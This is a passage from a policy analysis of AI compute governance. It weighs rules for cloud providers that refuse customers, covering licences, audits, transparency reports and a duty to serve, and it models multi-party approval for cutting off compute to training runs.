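A supplier also exercises power when it never reports a case to anybody, for instance by turning away an applicant or favouring its own AI business. Heim and colleagues are the main source of proposals on this, but several of the rules are inferences from other industries:

| Rule | Who proposes it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and spot checks for providers | Heim and colleagues | Fixed expenses, which weigh most on small providers |
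| Published criteria for refusing customers | Inference from utilities, which publish their terms of service | Violators learn what to avoid |
| Transparency reports | Inference from technology companies' reports on government requests | A small provider's figures may identify its customers |
| Audits of refusals | Inference from financial regulators' reviews of closed accounts | Someone has to investigate each case |
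| Compliance staff separate from the AI business | Inference from the barriers between departments of investment banks | Small firms need extra staff |
| A duty to serve lawful customers | Inference from utilities | Suppliers must take risks they would rather avoid |
| A safe harbour for service in good faith | Inference from the protection of banks that report suspicions | May excuse careless checks |

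A provider could publish some of its criteria and keep others secret. For example, it could announce that it refuses customers who won't name their owners, but not disclose the readings that lead its software to flag a possible training run. A customer could then challenge the ownership rule but not the software. Publishing exact thresholds, however, invites structuring, in which customers split up their work to stay below them.

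Transparency reports would be more informative for a hyperscaler than for a neocloud. If a neocloud with only one Chinese customer reported cutting off a Chinese customer, people in the industry would know which company it was. Reports could also leave out some of the most important cases, because the government may forbid a supplier to disclose a secret order.

An audit would estimate how many refused customers were innocent, which the research on banks could not do. An auditor could investigate 100 refusals chosen at random. If 60 of those customers were innocent, the true share would probably lie between about 50% and 70%. At the $10,000 per background report assumed earlier, the audit would cost $1 million. The result would still be uncertain, because refused customers would have to cooperate and those with something to hide might not.

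Separate compliance staff would help when a cloud company judges a customer that competes with its own AI laboratory. The staff would not report to the laboratory's managers, and the managers would not see customers' records. But the staff would still work for a company that profits if the competitor fails. Heim and colleagues worry more that a provider might help a developer it partly owns to make false reports. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and "sufficient independence" between providers and customers. They would also consider limiting what a provider may do on its own platform and using competition law to restrict the closest partnerships. Those measures would change incentives more than separating compliance staff would, though they might also cut off investment that young AI companies need.

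A duty to serve would require a supplier to accept any lawful customer who met its published terms and could pay. Heim and colleagues make the nearest proposal for compute, but their wish that it be "accessed in an equitable manner" is much vaguer. Electricity companies can usually supply one more household, but AI chips are scarce, so a supplier could always tell an unwelcome customer that it had none left. The duty would therefore work only with a public queue or some other rule for sharing out chips. The government would then have considerable say over who gets compute and when.

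The duty would also be unfair without a safe harbour. In the earlier example, a supplier earned $2 million from a customer and risked a $300 million penalty. If there is a 1% chance that the customer is forbidden, the expected penalty is $3 million, and a duty to serve would force the supplier to accept an average loss of $1 million. A safe harbour that covered nine breaches in ten would reduce the expected penalty to $300,000. The remote access rule already requires exporters to keep records of a data centre's customer checks, as National Law Review explains. A safe harbour could reverse the rule's presumption of knowledge for an exporter whose records are complete and contain no warning signs.

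Nearly all these rules would be hardest on small neoclouds. Holland & Knight already describes the remote access rule as a "significant new compliance burden". Suppose a provider needs five employees to answer alarms around the clock, at a total cost of $1 million a year. A neocloud with 758 H100s, all rented continuously at $5 an hour each, takes in $33 million a year, so the team costs 3% of its revenue. For a provider with 48,000 H100s rented at the same rate, the team costs about 0.05% of revenue.

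The total could be large, judging by what banks spend. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, more than 170 times the $229 million that the 2024 federal budget gave the Treasury's financial crime unit. Compute suppliers should spend much less because they have far fewer large customers to check. Heim and colleagues suggest that a standards agency such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could help by supporting free tools for the checks. Small providers could also share a compliance office, although one mistake by that office could shut a customer out of all of them.

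### Shutdowns that need several approvals

A single authority that can order a cut-off may abuse that power, and requiring several independent parties to agree would make abuse harder. Aarne and Petrie develop this idea for agreements between rival states in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Each AI chip would contain a security processor that enforces a set of rules. Changing the rules would require every approver's consent, though they also consider requiring only a supermajority.

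Their scheme mainly concerns general rules, which the companion paper *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes as safer than decisions about individual customers. If the same rules apply to everyone, whoever writes them cannot easily single out one developer. Both papers also allow for measures against a particular user, and requiring several parties to approve a cut-off would matter most in those cases.

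Suppose three bodies judge a proposed shutdown independently, and each is wrong 10% of the time:

| Approvals needed | Unjustified shutdowns that go ahead | Justified shutdowns that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 99.9% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% |

Requiring two approvals out of three looks like the best compromise, since it would prevent most wrongful shutdowns and block few justified ones. This calculation assumes that the three bodies make mistakes independently, but they may all rely on the same report from the same provider. Each body would need its own access to the evidence to be independent, and that would expose the customer's confidential information to more people.

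Approvals also take time. In the 72-hour case, three bodies that each took 48 hours could meet the deadline only by working at the same time. A party may also refuse for reasons unrelated to the evidence. If China had to approve the shutdown of a Chinese developer's training run, the United States could probably never obtain one. China would probably face the same obstacle if the United States had to approve the shutdown of an American developer's run.

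If licences expire and all three bodies must sign each renewal, any one of them can shut a customer down by doing nothing, even though the unanimity rule was meant to protect the customer. Aarne and Petrie's rules also expire unless someone updates them, so a disagreement could leave chips without valid rules. They discuss extending the old rules during a dispute, and having a basic set of rules as a fallback, which they compare to a bill of rights. An equivalent for a cloud customer would be a minimum level of service that nobody could withdraw without a hearing, perhaps enough to keep an existing product running but not to train a new model.

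The equipment has to be trustworthy too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same chip, which might lock itself if the two processors gave different answers. That could raise the cost of the security hardware from perhaps 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. It would stop either bloc from secretly loosening the rules, but either could apparently disable the other's chips by making its own processor give a different answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes remote licensing as politically speculative because of concerns about sovereignty. Cloud providers can already suspend accounts, so requiring several approvals would take only a law and a secure way to sign orders. A provider could still cut off a customer without the required signatures, because it controls the machines.
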